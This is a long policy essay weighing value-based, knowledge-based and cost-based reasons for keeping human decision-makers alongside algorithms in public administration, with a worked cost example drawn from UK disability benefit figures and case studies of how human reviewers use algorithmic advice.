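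The case for giving reasons is the most persuasive of these. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. Taylor had private information about her own case that a human was able to use.

Huq answers that one has to look at all the cases together, because people with bad claims will appeal too. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and 50 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 200 of the others. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time would correct 40 mistakes and make 40 new ones. Huq adds that wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim.

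The total in this example is still 100 mistakes, but 40 of them are now wrongful awards, and wrongful refusals have fallen from 100 to 60. Dworkin notes that criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they accept some loss of accuracy to avoid the worse kind of mistake. If wrongly refusing a disabled person does greater moral harm than paying someone who does not qualify, the appeals are worth having. Huq would object that an undeserved award may use up money that a needier person should get, which is a serious point when the budget is fixed.

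The evidence on human review is also more mixed than Huq suggests. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions worse by overriding them, and the growth in sentencing differences between federal judges after the Supreme Court made sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* likewise argues against individual appeals, but includes contrary evidence from Michigan. Between 2013 and 2015, a system called MiDAS flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85 percent of these findings were false. When officials worked with the system, about 44 percent were false. These figures suggest that human review can improve on a bad enough system, although the officials may have handled different cases and their error rate was still very high.

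Huq grants that statistical evidence is unsuitable for some purposes. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who looks at it and someone who only knows that figure may both believe it is blue now, but only the first would have believed otherwise if it had been green. Similarly, if an agency punishes people because they resemble past fraudsters, honest behaviour will not protect them, so the punishment deters nobody. This problem matters much less for predictions than for findings about past conduct, such as fraud. Even for those findings, the remedy may be evidence of what the person did, which software can examine too.

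Huq is less convincing on the value of taking part for its own sake. Part of the argument is a prediction that our children may find it normal for machines to decide. If they do, V as a preference would shrink, but a right need not disappear because people have stopped noticing its violation. Huq also avoids relying on dignity because the word is vague, citing a survey that found five different meanings in the Supreme Court's opinions. Susienka's later argument answers this objection by specifying what respect requires. The legal scholar T. R. S. Allan bases the law's moral claim to obedience on citizens' participation. Huq does not find this idea compelling but admits in a footnote to having no complete answer to it. Huq's article therefore does not refute the principled, value-based version of the claim, though it offers little support for it.

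### Better decisions and different decisions

When a system is flawed, Huq thinks people should have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that meets good technical standards and respects equality, privacy and due process. Cary Coglianese takes up this idea in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), arguing that people should get whichever kind of decision is better and may one day demand a right to be judged by machines. Some claimants now wait years for overloaded officials who then give them little attention, so many might already prefer an automated system.

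Applying Coglianese's principle requires deciding what makes one decision better than another. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8 of every 100 eligible claimants and software wrongly refuses 5. If "better" means more accurate, claimants have a right to the software. Susienka could accept the principle and say that a decision is better in one respect when somebody has taken responsibility for it. The agency would then have to weigh recognition for all 100 claimants against three fewer wrongful refusals.

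Dworkin's distinction makes that comparison harder for those who defend human decisions. The three extra people whom officials wrongly refuse suffer an injustice as well as losing money, so their rights are at stake too. Anyone who insists on a human decision whatever the results has to explain to those three why the other claimants' recognition matters more. This is easier to explain if the alternative system is only cheaper and has the same error rate.

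Another objection to Coglianese is that replacing a person with a machine changes the question being decided. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) that automation pushes decisions towards whatever can be counted. For example, a sentencing tool's prediction of reoffending may distract a judge from considering how much reoffending should matter to the sentence. A college that relies on grades and test scores may overlook an applicant's unusual experience.

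Solove and Matsumi's argument combines several kinds of reason. Their objection that turning a life into data loses relevant details is about knowledge, and it has weakened now that language models can read caseworkers' notes. Their objection that a tool ignores remorse or the balance of a college class is about an omitted payoff, meaning something that matters to the decision but that the tool leaves out of its goal. Their objection that machines feel nothing relies partly on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions contain intelligence and help people see what matters, which is also a claim about what humans know. This last objection becomes value-based only if someone thinks that a person deserves a decision-maker who feels something, even when feeling would not change the decision.

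They also argue that human inconsistency can be useful. Suppose ten employers each have their own prejudices. An applicant whom one employer rejects may do well with another, but if all ten use the same biased software, they will all reject the same applicants. This is a good reason to avoid relying on a single system, but it concerns results, and several different systems might provide the same protection.

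### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly avoided an absolute right to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, comes closest. As Huq explains, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right is based on a value, because it applies however accurate the system is.

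The exceptions in Article 22 show that its requirement for a human decision does not rest entirely on principle. Organisations may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights partly reflect a knowledge-based reason, since the person may have information that the system lacks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that firms could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

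The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight mainly out of concern for results. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used for benefits, hiring and education, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and override or stop them. The stated purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the overseer is useful insofar as she notices what the system has missed. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Anyone who has to comply should check which dates, and which wording of the GDPR's Article 22, are now in force.

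Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the British version of Article 22. It lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, provided they inform people and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Making human intervention a safeguard available on request fits either kind of cost-based reason. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would cover a typical disability claim.

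Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, ties the human's role to the stakes. Departments rate each system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two highest, which resembles Susienka's focus on high-stakes decisions. The requirement for a human decision still applies when a system becomes more accurate, so it works like a principled reason, whatever the drafters' motives. Human involvement is optional at the lower levels, as one would expect if the reason were cost-based.

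In the United States, *Mathews* leaves agencies considerable freedom, but courts have set some limits. Huq cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. According to Solove and Matsumi, the same court defended using such scores because they give the judge more complete information. The ruling therefore keeps a human decision-maker as a matter of due process and treats the algorithm as a source of information.

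In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) writes that federal agencies now report 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo warns against responding with ever more procedure, noting that it took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number in an air-quality standard. Caputo would instead have courts defer to agencies that audit their systems against set standards. Such audits would serve Huq's right to a well-calibrated system, but an agency could pass them all without giving any claimant the recognition Susienka describes.

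## Weighing the reasons against cost: a worked example

An agency has to know what a human decision costs, whether or not it owes claimants one. The hypothetical agency in this example decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and each wrong decision does an average of £500 of harm in total to everyone affected. Officials cost £40 per claim and get 12 percent of claims wrong, while software costs £2 per claim and gets 9 percent wrong.

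### Officials or software throughout

The expected cost of a claim is the cost of deciding it plus the error rate times £500.

- Officials: £40 + 0.12 × £500 = £100
- Software: £2 + 0.09 × £500 = £47

Officials therefore cost £53 more per claim. In the inequality K − E + V > C, C is £38, the difference in the cost of deciding, and K − E is −£15, because officials make three more mistakes in every 100 claims. So keeping officials throughout is worthwhile only if V, the value of having a human decide, apart from the result, is more than £53 per claim.

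This £53 is the *break-even procedural value*. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for comparing the costs and benefits of proposals, calls such a figure a *switching value* and suggests using it for benefits that nobody can price. The analyst works out how much the benefit would have to be worth, then explains whether past evidence makes that likely. The agency needs only a reason to think V is above or below £53, not an exact figure.

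### Claims where officials know more

Suppose that in 10,000 of the claims, the right decision depends on circumstances the form does not cover. Claimants can tick a box to say so, which lets the agency identify these claims. The software cannot tell what the circumstances are, but officials can ask. Officials get 10 percent of these claims wrong, and the software gets 30 percent wrong. The overall error rates are the same as before, so the rates for the other 90,000 claims can be calculated from these figures.

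| | 10,000 flagged claims | 90,000 other claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' mistakes | 1,000 (10%) | 11,000 (12.2%) | 12,000 (12%) |
| Software's mistakes | 3,000 (30%) | 6,000 (6.7%) | 9,000 (9%) |

Using software throughout would prevent 3,000 mistakes overall but triple the number of mistakes in flagged claims. K − E is £100 in a flagged claim and about −£28 in any other, and the −£15 is the average across all claims. An agency that looked only at the average would miss a good knowledge-based reason for keeping some officials.

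It could instead have the software screen every claim and send only the flagged ones to officials. The cost per claim, averaged over all 100,000, is then:

- £2 for the software
- 0.1 × £40 = £4 for the officials
- 0.1 × 0.10 × £500 = £5 for mistakes in flagged claims
- 0.06 × £500 = £30 for mistakes in the other claims, since 6,000 is 6 percent of the total.

This comes to £41, £6 less than using software alone. Using an official for a flagged claim costs £40 and prevents £100 of expected harm.

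The saving depends on good screening. If half of the people with unusual circumstances fail to tick the box, the cost rises to £44. If they all tick it, but 10,000 people with ordinary claims do too, the cost rises to £47.78. This is slightly more than using software alone, because officials are more expensive and less accurate on ordinary claims.

### Paying to record the missing facts

Suppose the agency then adds questions about these circumstances to its form. Writing the questions, processing the answers and retraining the software together cost £1 per claim, and the software's error rate in the flagged claims falls from 30 to 10 percent. The software now makes 1,000 mistakes in those claims and 6,000 in the rest, so full automation costs £2 + £1 + 0.07 × £500 = £38 per claim.

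| Arrangement | Cost of deciding | Mistakes a year | Cost of mistakes | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials throughout | £40 | 12,000 | £60 | £100 |
| Software throughout | £2 | 9,000 | £45 | £47 |
| Software, with officials for flagged claims | £6 | 7,000 | £35 | £41 |
| Software with the new questions | £3 | 7,000 | £35 | £38 |

The knowledge-based reason for keeping officials no longer applies, because they no longer make fewer mistakes than the algorithm in either group. Having officials decide every case would now need a procedural value of £62 to match full automation. Claimants may care about a human decision as much as before, but full automation has become £9 better.

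Recording the facts is worthwhile at £1 per claim, but would not be at a much higher cost. Officials were already handling the flagged claims well, for a total of £41, so the new questions are worth at most £4 per claim. To break even, they must cut the software's error rate in flagged claims to 16 percent. If they cut it only to 20 percent, full automation costs £43 and the agency should leave those claims with officials. If people's circumstances keep changing, the agency will also have to pay for further questions.

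Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has paid to collect missing facts about claims for Personal Independence Payment (PIP). In 2019, staff reconsidering disputed decisions began contacting claimants for more evidence. According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026), the share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent in January 2019 to 39 percent that December, but had fallen back to 26 percent by early 2026. According to figures in Parallel Parliament, tribunals reversed 6,300 decisions because of new documents in 2016, but only 300 in the first nine months of 2023. That decline began before 2019, so the new approach cannot explain all of it. Reversals based on spoken evidence did not disappear in the same way, which suggests that documents are easier to collect early than spoken evidence.

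Even after the invented agency has recorded the facts, a value-based reason might justify keeping officials for the flagged claims. Full automation is only £3 cheaper per claim than the split arrangement, or £30 for each claim that an official decides. If the claimants whose claims are flagged value a human decision at £50, the agency should keep the officials and doesn't need the new questions. If all claimants value a human decision equally, its procedural value must be about £66 for having officials decide every claim to be better than both the split arrangement and full automation.

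### Figures from a real benefit

PIP decisions give some idea of whether the invented figures are realistic. The National Audit Office's *Transforming health assessments for disability benefits* (2023) reports that DWP or a tribunal later overturned 12 percent of decisions on claims between 2018 and 2022. *The cost of not getting Personal Independence Payment decisions right first time* (Latimer, Shah and colleagues, 2021) puts the share at one in five for 2019/20, but it adds awards changed at reconsideration to successful appeals, so it may count some claimants twice if they succeeded at both stages. For decisions between 2021 and 2025, DWP reports that claimants asked for reconsideration in 20 percent of cases and appealed in 7 percent. The decisions changed at each stage add up to roughly 7.5 percent of all decisions so far.

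None of these is quite an error rate. Tribunals sometimes disagree with officials about the same facts, many claimants with a good case find the process too stressful to pursue, and hardly anyone appeals against an award that is too generous. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) instead uses a specialist team's checks on a sample of claims, which do not depend on who complains. Whichever method an agency chooses, it has to use it for both officials and software, because comparing officials' lost appeals with the software's mistakes in a laboratory test would be meaningless.

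The cost of a human decision is hard to find. In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that the department does not know what a PIP assessment costs by telephone, by video or in person (Parallel Parliament). The nearest substitute is the cost of a reconsideration, which was about £62 in 2017/18 (DWP). The average was £113 in 2021–22 and £87 in 2023–24 (DWP, 2024), and Parallel Parliament gives £82 for 2024–25. The £40 invented for this example is therefore rather low, unless a first decision is much quicker than a reconsideration.

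Appeals cost far more. Latimer and colleagues estimate that each one costs DWP £285 to £399. The tribunal's own costs averaged £571 per case in 2018–19 and £1,091 in 2021–22 across all kinds of social security case, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Written Question*.

The £500 of harm is the hardest figure to check. Big Issue reports that PIP pays just over £100 a week at the standard rate and £184 at the full rate. Latimer and colleagues found that claimants who appealed waited an average of 38 weeks between the first decision and the final one. Someone wrongly refused the standard rate would therefore go without about £3,800 during that wait, although they would receive the missed payments if their appeal succeeded.

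But HM Treasury classes benefit payments as transfers, meaning the government keeps whatever the claimant loses. The harm to society comes from hardship during the wait, the cost of correcting the mistake, and the greater value of a pound to a poor household. To adjust for this last effect, the Treasury divides the national median income by the group's median income, both adjusted for household size, and raises the result to the power of 1.3. For a group with half the national median income, each pound counts as 2^1.3, or £2.46. If a wrongful refusal permanently costs such a household £1,000, the net loss to society is £2,460 − £1,000 = £1,460. An average of £500 is plausible only if many of the agency's mistakes are smaller than this.

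### Changing the inputs

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) tests an invented project by changing one uncertain cost and holding the others fixed. Raising equipment costs by 40 percent cuts the project's net value from £582,000 to £432,000, but the project is still worth doing because its net value remains positive. The same method can be used here, with several values taken from PIP.

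| Input changed | Officials throughout | Software alone | Officials for flagged claims | Software with new questions | Break-even procedural value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £47 | £41 | £38 | £62 |
| An official's decision costs £82 | £142 | £47 | £45.20 | £38 | £104 |
| An official's decision costs £113 | £173 | £47 | £48.30 | £38 | £135 |
| Officials get 7.5% wrong overall | £77.50 | £47 | £41 | £38 | £39.50 |
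| Officials get 19% wrong overall | £135 | £47 | £41 | £38 | £97 |
| A mistake does £5,000 of harm | £640 | £452 | £356 | £353 | £287 |
| The new questions cost £5 per claim | £100 | £47 | £41 | £42 | £58 |

The last column compares having officials decide every claim with the fully automated system that uses the new questions. At £113 per decision, officials are no longer worth keeping even for the flagged claims, where they prevent only £100 of harm per claim.

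Greater accuracy alone would not make officials cheaper than full automation here, because even officials who never made a mistake would cost £40 per claim, £2 more than automation. Their accuracy matters much more when mistakes are serious. If each mistake does £5,000 of harm, having officials decide every claim is the cheaper choice as long as they get fewer than about 6.3 percent wrong.

The £2 for software also leaves out the cost of building it. HM Treasury would normally assess such a project over ten years and discount future costs and benefits by 3.5 percent a year. Ten years of claims then have a discounted total of about 832,000, so a system that costs £5 million to build adds about £6 to each claim and lowers the break-even procedural value to £56. If the project costs twice as much as planned, the break-even value falls to £50. The Treasury requires officials to raise their cost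 estimates at the outset because such overruns are common. It also tells them to ignore money already spent, so the break-even value returns to £62 once the system is built. An agency that waits until then to ask whether claimants want a human will therefore need a stronger case for keeping one.

Waiting time, by contrast, raises the figure. According to DWP, the median new PIP claim took 18 weeks in April 2026. If software saved ten of those weeks, and each week saved were worth £3 to the average claimant, keeping officials throughout would need to have a procedural value of £92 to justify its cost.

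### Counting accuracy twice

Suppose a survey finds that claimants would pay £70 on average for a human decision. Of this, £50 comes from their belief that officials make ten fewer mistakes per 100 claims than the software, at £500 per mistake. The other £20 is procedural value. The full £70 is more than £62, which seems to give the agency a good reason to keep its officials, but the procedural value alone is less than £62.

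The agency has already counted accuracy in K − E. Officials in fact make five more mistakes per 100 claims than the software with the new questions, so K − E is −£25, and C is £37. With the correct V of £20, the left side of the inequality is −£25 + £20 = −£5, which is below £37. With the survey's £70, it is £45, and the agency would wrongly keep officials throughout because it had counted accuracy twice, as a cost based on its records and as a benefit based on claimants' mistaken belief.

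The magazine Prospect describes a famous version of this error. A new railway shortens journeys, which makes land near the stations more valuable. A planner may count the time saved or the rise in land values, but not both.

Other items can also be counted twice. If the £500 already includes the cost of appeals, the agency must not add appeals separately. If it includes claimants' distress at a wrongful refusal, a survey about the value of a hearing should not count that distress again. Asking claimants the same-decisions question helps keep accuracy and distress out of V, but their answers are still only a rough guide. HM Treasury warns that people's statements about what they would pay are often biased or inconsistent, and prefers evidence from what they actually do.

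### The price of a right

If claimants have a right to a human decision, the agency has to rule out full automation before it compares any costs. The £62 is then the cost of honouring the right, and it adds up to £6.2 million a year. This is not an argument against the right, just as the cost of polling stations is not an argument against the right to vote. The legislature still needs the figure, because an agency that has to provide human decisions without the money for them will probably rush them.

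The cost of satisfying a right can also be reduced. HM Treasury recommends *cost-effectiveness analysis* when several options would deliver the same thing, which here means finding the cheapest arrangement that satisfies the right. If claimants may choose software and only 20 percent insist on an official, the price falls to £1.24 million, provided the claims of that 20 percent are typical. If officials decide every claim but use the new questions and the software's recommendations, and so make only 7,000 mistakes, the cost is £40 + £3 + £35 = £78 per claim and the price is £4 million. Whether this second arrangement still satisfies the right depends on how much of the deciding the officials do themselves.

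### Who bears the cost

Of the £62, £37 is the extra cost of deciding claims and £25 is the harm from extra mistakes. Each year, taxpayers would pay an extra £3.7 million for officials to decide every claim, and 5,000 more wrong decisions would cause £2.5 million of harm. The right would harm some claimants, who would lose their benefits by mistake and might never learn that the software would have paid them.

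Automation also makes some people worse off. Officials may lose their jobs, and claimants who wanted a person to decide lose whatever that was worth to them. The new questions also take claimants' time, which the £1 does not include. At five minutes each, claimants would spend more than 8,000 hours a year on them. With the original form, the losses from automation would have fallen mostly on people with unusual circumstances, who make up a tenth of claimants but would have suffered a third of the software's mistakes.

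HM Treasury asks analysts to consider effects on other public bodies, households, businesses and charities, as well as on the agency itself. Latimer and colleagues describe a case that shows why this matters when a decision is wrong. A 65-year-old man with diabetes, asthma and depression lost his PIP after a reassessment, and eventually won his appeal. Losing PIP meant his total benefits were capped, which cut his housing benefit to 50p a week, and his wife lost her carer's allowance. He fell more than £4,000 behind with the rent before the council paid it off, and the family relied on a food bank and supermarket vouchers.

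They calculate that if only one in 100 people who successfully challenged a decision in 2019/20 had needed help with homelessness while waiting, the cost would have been £4.4 million. Little of this would appear in the benefit agency's own accounts, where a wrongful refusal looks like a saving unless the claimant appeals. An agency that used only those accounts to choose between officials and software would give too little weight to accuracy, whichever was more accurate.

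## Giving the human a role that fits the reason

An agency can have a good reason for keeping a human and still give that human the wrong job. In the worked example, sending flagged claims to officials saved money because the officials asked claimants about circumstances the form left out. If the officials had just reread the form, the agency would have paid £40 a claim for a review based on the same information the software had used.

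| Reason for keeping a human | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The human knows something the system lacks | She sees what the system cannot, gets the cases where it matters and records what she saw | She has only the system's data, or nobody uses what she notices |
| A person should decide, or answer for the decision | She hears the claimant, can change the result and gives reasons, or the claimant can appeal to someone who does | She has no authority or no time |
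| The agency should follow a fixed procedure | The agency gives notice of its rules and applies them evenly, perhaps with no human in each case | Officials depart from the rules without explanation |

### Policies that ask for any human

Most rules on human oversight do not distinguish between these jobs. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff could use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

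Green concluded that people mostly could not do what these policies expected. They relied on inaccurate advice and discounted accurate advice. Explaining an algorithm's output did not help much, and sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. But many of the studies behind this conclusion used volunteers in laboratory tasks, who seldom have any information of their own. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against adding an arbitrary person than against adding someone who has relevant information.

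### Reviewers with nothing to add

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an experiment of this kind. They asked 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. In one group, the chosen estimate automatically became the participant's answer, while the other group could change it first.

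When participants could not change the model's estimate, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. Letting them change it raised this share by 7 percentage points but also increased their average error slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

They changed 63 percent of the estimates, so they were not just approving whatever they saw. But they changed the least accurate quarter of estimates less often than the rest (60 percent against 64 percent), and by smaller amounts. A likely explanation is that the model had used the same nine facts. Its estimate was far off when a student was unlike others with the same profile, and nothing in the profile could reveal that, so U was empty.

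Staff who know more can do better. Green mentions that workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such staff were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

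The system also has to send such people the right cases. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, agencies often wrongly assume that software will hand over unusual cases. It may not do so, even when its output is very uncertain, unless its designers have built in a way. The briefing suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, a claimant's declared income conflicts with the records. Some missing facts leave no trace in the data, but an agency can catch some of these by letting claimants flag their own cases and by giving officials a random sample of ordinary ones.

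### Admissions officers and their scores

Lee and colleagues tested whether experienced reviewers are swayed by the particular score they see. A selective American university used a model to score 19,545 applications from 1 to 10 in its 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two versions of the model on slightly different sets of past years. The versions were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw.

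Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect could still matter to applicants, because only about 4 percent of this group got in and the confidence interval extends to roughly one percentage point, a quarter of that admission rate.

The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it while ignoring modest differences. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which, and the experiment does not show that the officers corrected the model's mistakes. But the officers' role did suit a knowledge-based reason for keeping human decisions. They had recommendation letters that the model never received, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, with no cut-off.

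Prison staff in Catalonia have a much narrower role. They use RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes how they see the system's assessment first, then press one button to accept it or another to modify it, and cites a finding that they agree with it 96.8 percent of the time. Staff never have to state their own view, so nobody can tell whether they had one. If they wrote down a forecast before seeing the system's, the prison service could test whether they know anything that the system's forecast leaves out.

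### When an informed official should decide

An official may have useful information and still be the wrong person to make the decision. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an agency that can either act on an algorithm's prediction or hand the case to someone who knows more but has different priorities.

Suppose a child-welfare agency thinks missing a case of abuse is four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, so it wants to investigate whenever the risk is above 20 percent. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and would open one only above 40 percent. The algorithm puts a family's risk at 30 percent, and what the social worker knows is equally likely to raise or lower that estimate. The table counts an unnecessary investigation as a harm of 1.

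| Risk, given what the worker knows | What he does | Average harm if he decides | Average harm if the agency acts on the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 50 percent | Investigates only at 50 percent | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 25 or 35 percent | Never investigates | 1.20 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the agency would have made the same choices if it had known what the worker knows. Xu proves that handing over the decision helps only if the worker's information could lead to either action and the agency would agree with him each time. In the second row, every conclusion he could reach falls in the range where he and the agency disagree.

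A better-informed worker can even increase harm. Suppose the algorithm's estimate is 50 percent. If the worker's information moves it only to 45 or 55 percent, he will always investigate, and the average harm is 0.5. If his information moves it to 35 or 65 percent, he will drop the case at 35 percent, and the average harm rises to 0.875. Training staff to notice more may therefore increase harm if they do not share the agency's aims.

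Xu assumes that the agency knows the worker's priorities and that the worker keeps his information to himself. A real agency could ask him to write down what he saw and let someone else decide. The agency could then use his knowledge without his dislike of investigations affecting the decision, unless he left out details that might lead to one.

### When departing from advice is costly

An official who shares the agency's aims may still fail to use what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model someone who personally suffers more for a mistake if she made it by departing from a recommendation.

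Suppose wrongly jailing a defendant causes 1 unit of harm, and releasing one who then misses court causes 3. A judge should release anyone whose risk of missing court is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge would suffer blame equivalent to another 6 units for releasing a defendant who then missed court. She will release him only if his risk is at most 1/(1 + 3 + 6), or 10 percent.

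If his risk is 20 percent given everything she knows, release is the better choice, because the expected harm is 0.6 from releasing him and 0.8 from jailing him. But once she counts the blame, her expected loss from releasing him is 1.8, so she jails him. She has good private information and shares the agency's aims, but she makes the same decision she would have made without that information. Someone reading the file would probably think she agreed with the algorithm.

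McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making a recommendation less often if people are afraid to depart from it, or giving none when the algorithm is unsure. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports a test of a related idea in an online hiring task, where each participant made 25 decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when they were uncertain. People using it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that made this three-way comparison, and people with an algorithm's help came first in only 16.

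Managers can also make it easier for staff to depart from a system's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations that measure how many cases staff complete should not let overrides harm an official's career. It also recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, though neither measure protects judges from criticism in the press.

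### Someone to hear the claimant

Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, separates two things people expect from a human in a legal decision: discretion to fit the law to the case, and an encounter in which the person feels heard. An agency can easily provide one without the other, for example by using a friendly interviewer who cannot change the result, or a senior official who decides from the file without meeting the claimant. A claimant who wants to explain herself to whoever decides needs both from the same person.

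The EDPS briefing gives the example of Ofqual's external advisory group, which had no authority in 2020 to change how the exam-grading algorithm was used. Reviewers also need enough time. One who handles 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little time to hear anyone's case.

If claimants mainly want to reach a human when they need one, a right of appeal may be enough, and it costs much less than giving everyone a hearing. Green objects that appeals burden people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. An agency can reduce this problem by explaining in the refusal letter how to appeal and letting people start an appeal by telephone. Whoever hears the appeal should not have to justify a reversal to the team that runs the software.

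### Consistency without a human in each case

Someone who values a fixed procedure may not want an official involved in individual cases. The agency can publish its rules, announce changes before they take effect and run the same test claims through every new version of the software. Somebody still has to check that the program follows the rules, but that person does not need to approve each claim.

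A reviewer of individual cases is also badly placed to ensure equal treatment. EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system's designers had programmed it for fairness. Discrimination often shows up only across many decisions, so someone looking at a single application may be unable to detect it. An audit that compares results for different groups is more likely to find it.

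*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines how a Dutch register of public algorithms describes Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers apply legal rules. According to the register, caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this "a comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may defer to a tool that they think simply implements the law. Even if caseworkers really do have the final say, that is not much comfort to a citizen who wants consistency. She would learn more from the rules and a list of the permitted exceptions.

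### Aged-care assessors in Australia

Australia's aged-care tool shows how these roles can conflict. According to internal papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, from November 2025 assessors could still override the tool to recommend some short-term care or residential care, but not to change someone's level of continuing support at home. The department wanted "consistent and equitable outcomes", which is a reason for a fixed procedure. But it also told assessors that their clinical judgement was critical in completing the assessment.

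This division of labour makes sense if the tool's questions capture everything that matters. The department had little basis for assuming that they did. Its consultants, Taylor Fry, had reviewed data from 22,002 trial assessments, but it was not their job to judge whether the system worked well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected funding. Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing heard evidence that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch.

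When people complained about wrong results, the department blamed the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the department later let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, but not overrule the result. Editing helps if an assessor entered something incorrectly. But if every answer is true and the result is still wrong, she can fix it only by entering something false, which would also spoil the data the department needs to improve the tool.

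In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) adds that the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. According to Aged Care Guide, a broader bill before the Senate would let assessors vary a result on clinical grounds. Each decision notice would also have to describe the tool's part in the decision, and people would gain a right to a review.

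Each provision addresses a different reason for involving a human. The override lets assessors use their knowledge, the notice helps people check the procedure, and the review gives them someone who can answer for the decision. The override could bring back the uneven treatment the department wanted to prevent, so assessors should have to record the fact that justified each change.

### Reasons used as cover

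Green also criticizes oversight policies for protecting agencies more than the public. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that a human would review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

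Some mismatches between a stated reason and the human's actual job are easy to spot.

| Stated reason | Warning sign | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Reviewers never see or speak to the person and have only the system's data | Which recent decisions turned on a fact the system lacked? |
| Dignity | The reviewer approves everything within a minute or two | What did the claimant tell her, and could she have decided otherwise? |
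| Accountability | The reviewer signs the decision but cannot change it | Who answers for a fault in the software? |
| Consistency | Nobody may override the result, but assessors fill in the form differently | Do several assessors get the same result for the same person? |

The override rate, or how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations, is not enough on its own to show whether human review serves its purpose. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses override records to judge whether oversight is real or nominal. If software gets nine claims in every 100 wrong and reviewers change only one, they are missing at least eight mistakes. But frequent overrides can also do harm, as most of the bail judges' overrides did. If the aim is to give claimants a hearing, an official who listens carefully may achieve it even while agreeing with the software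 every time.

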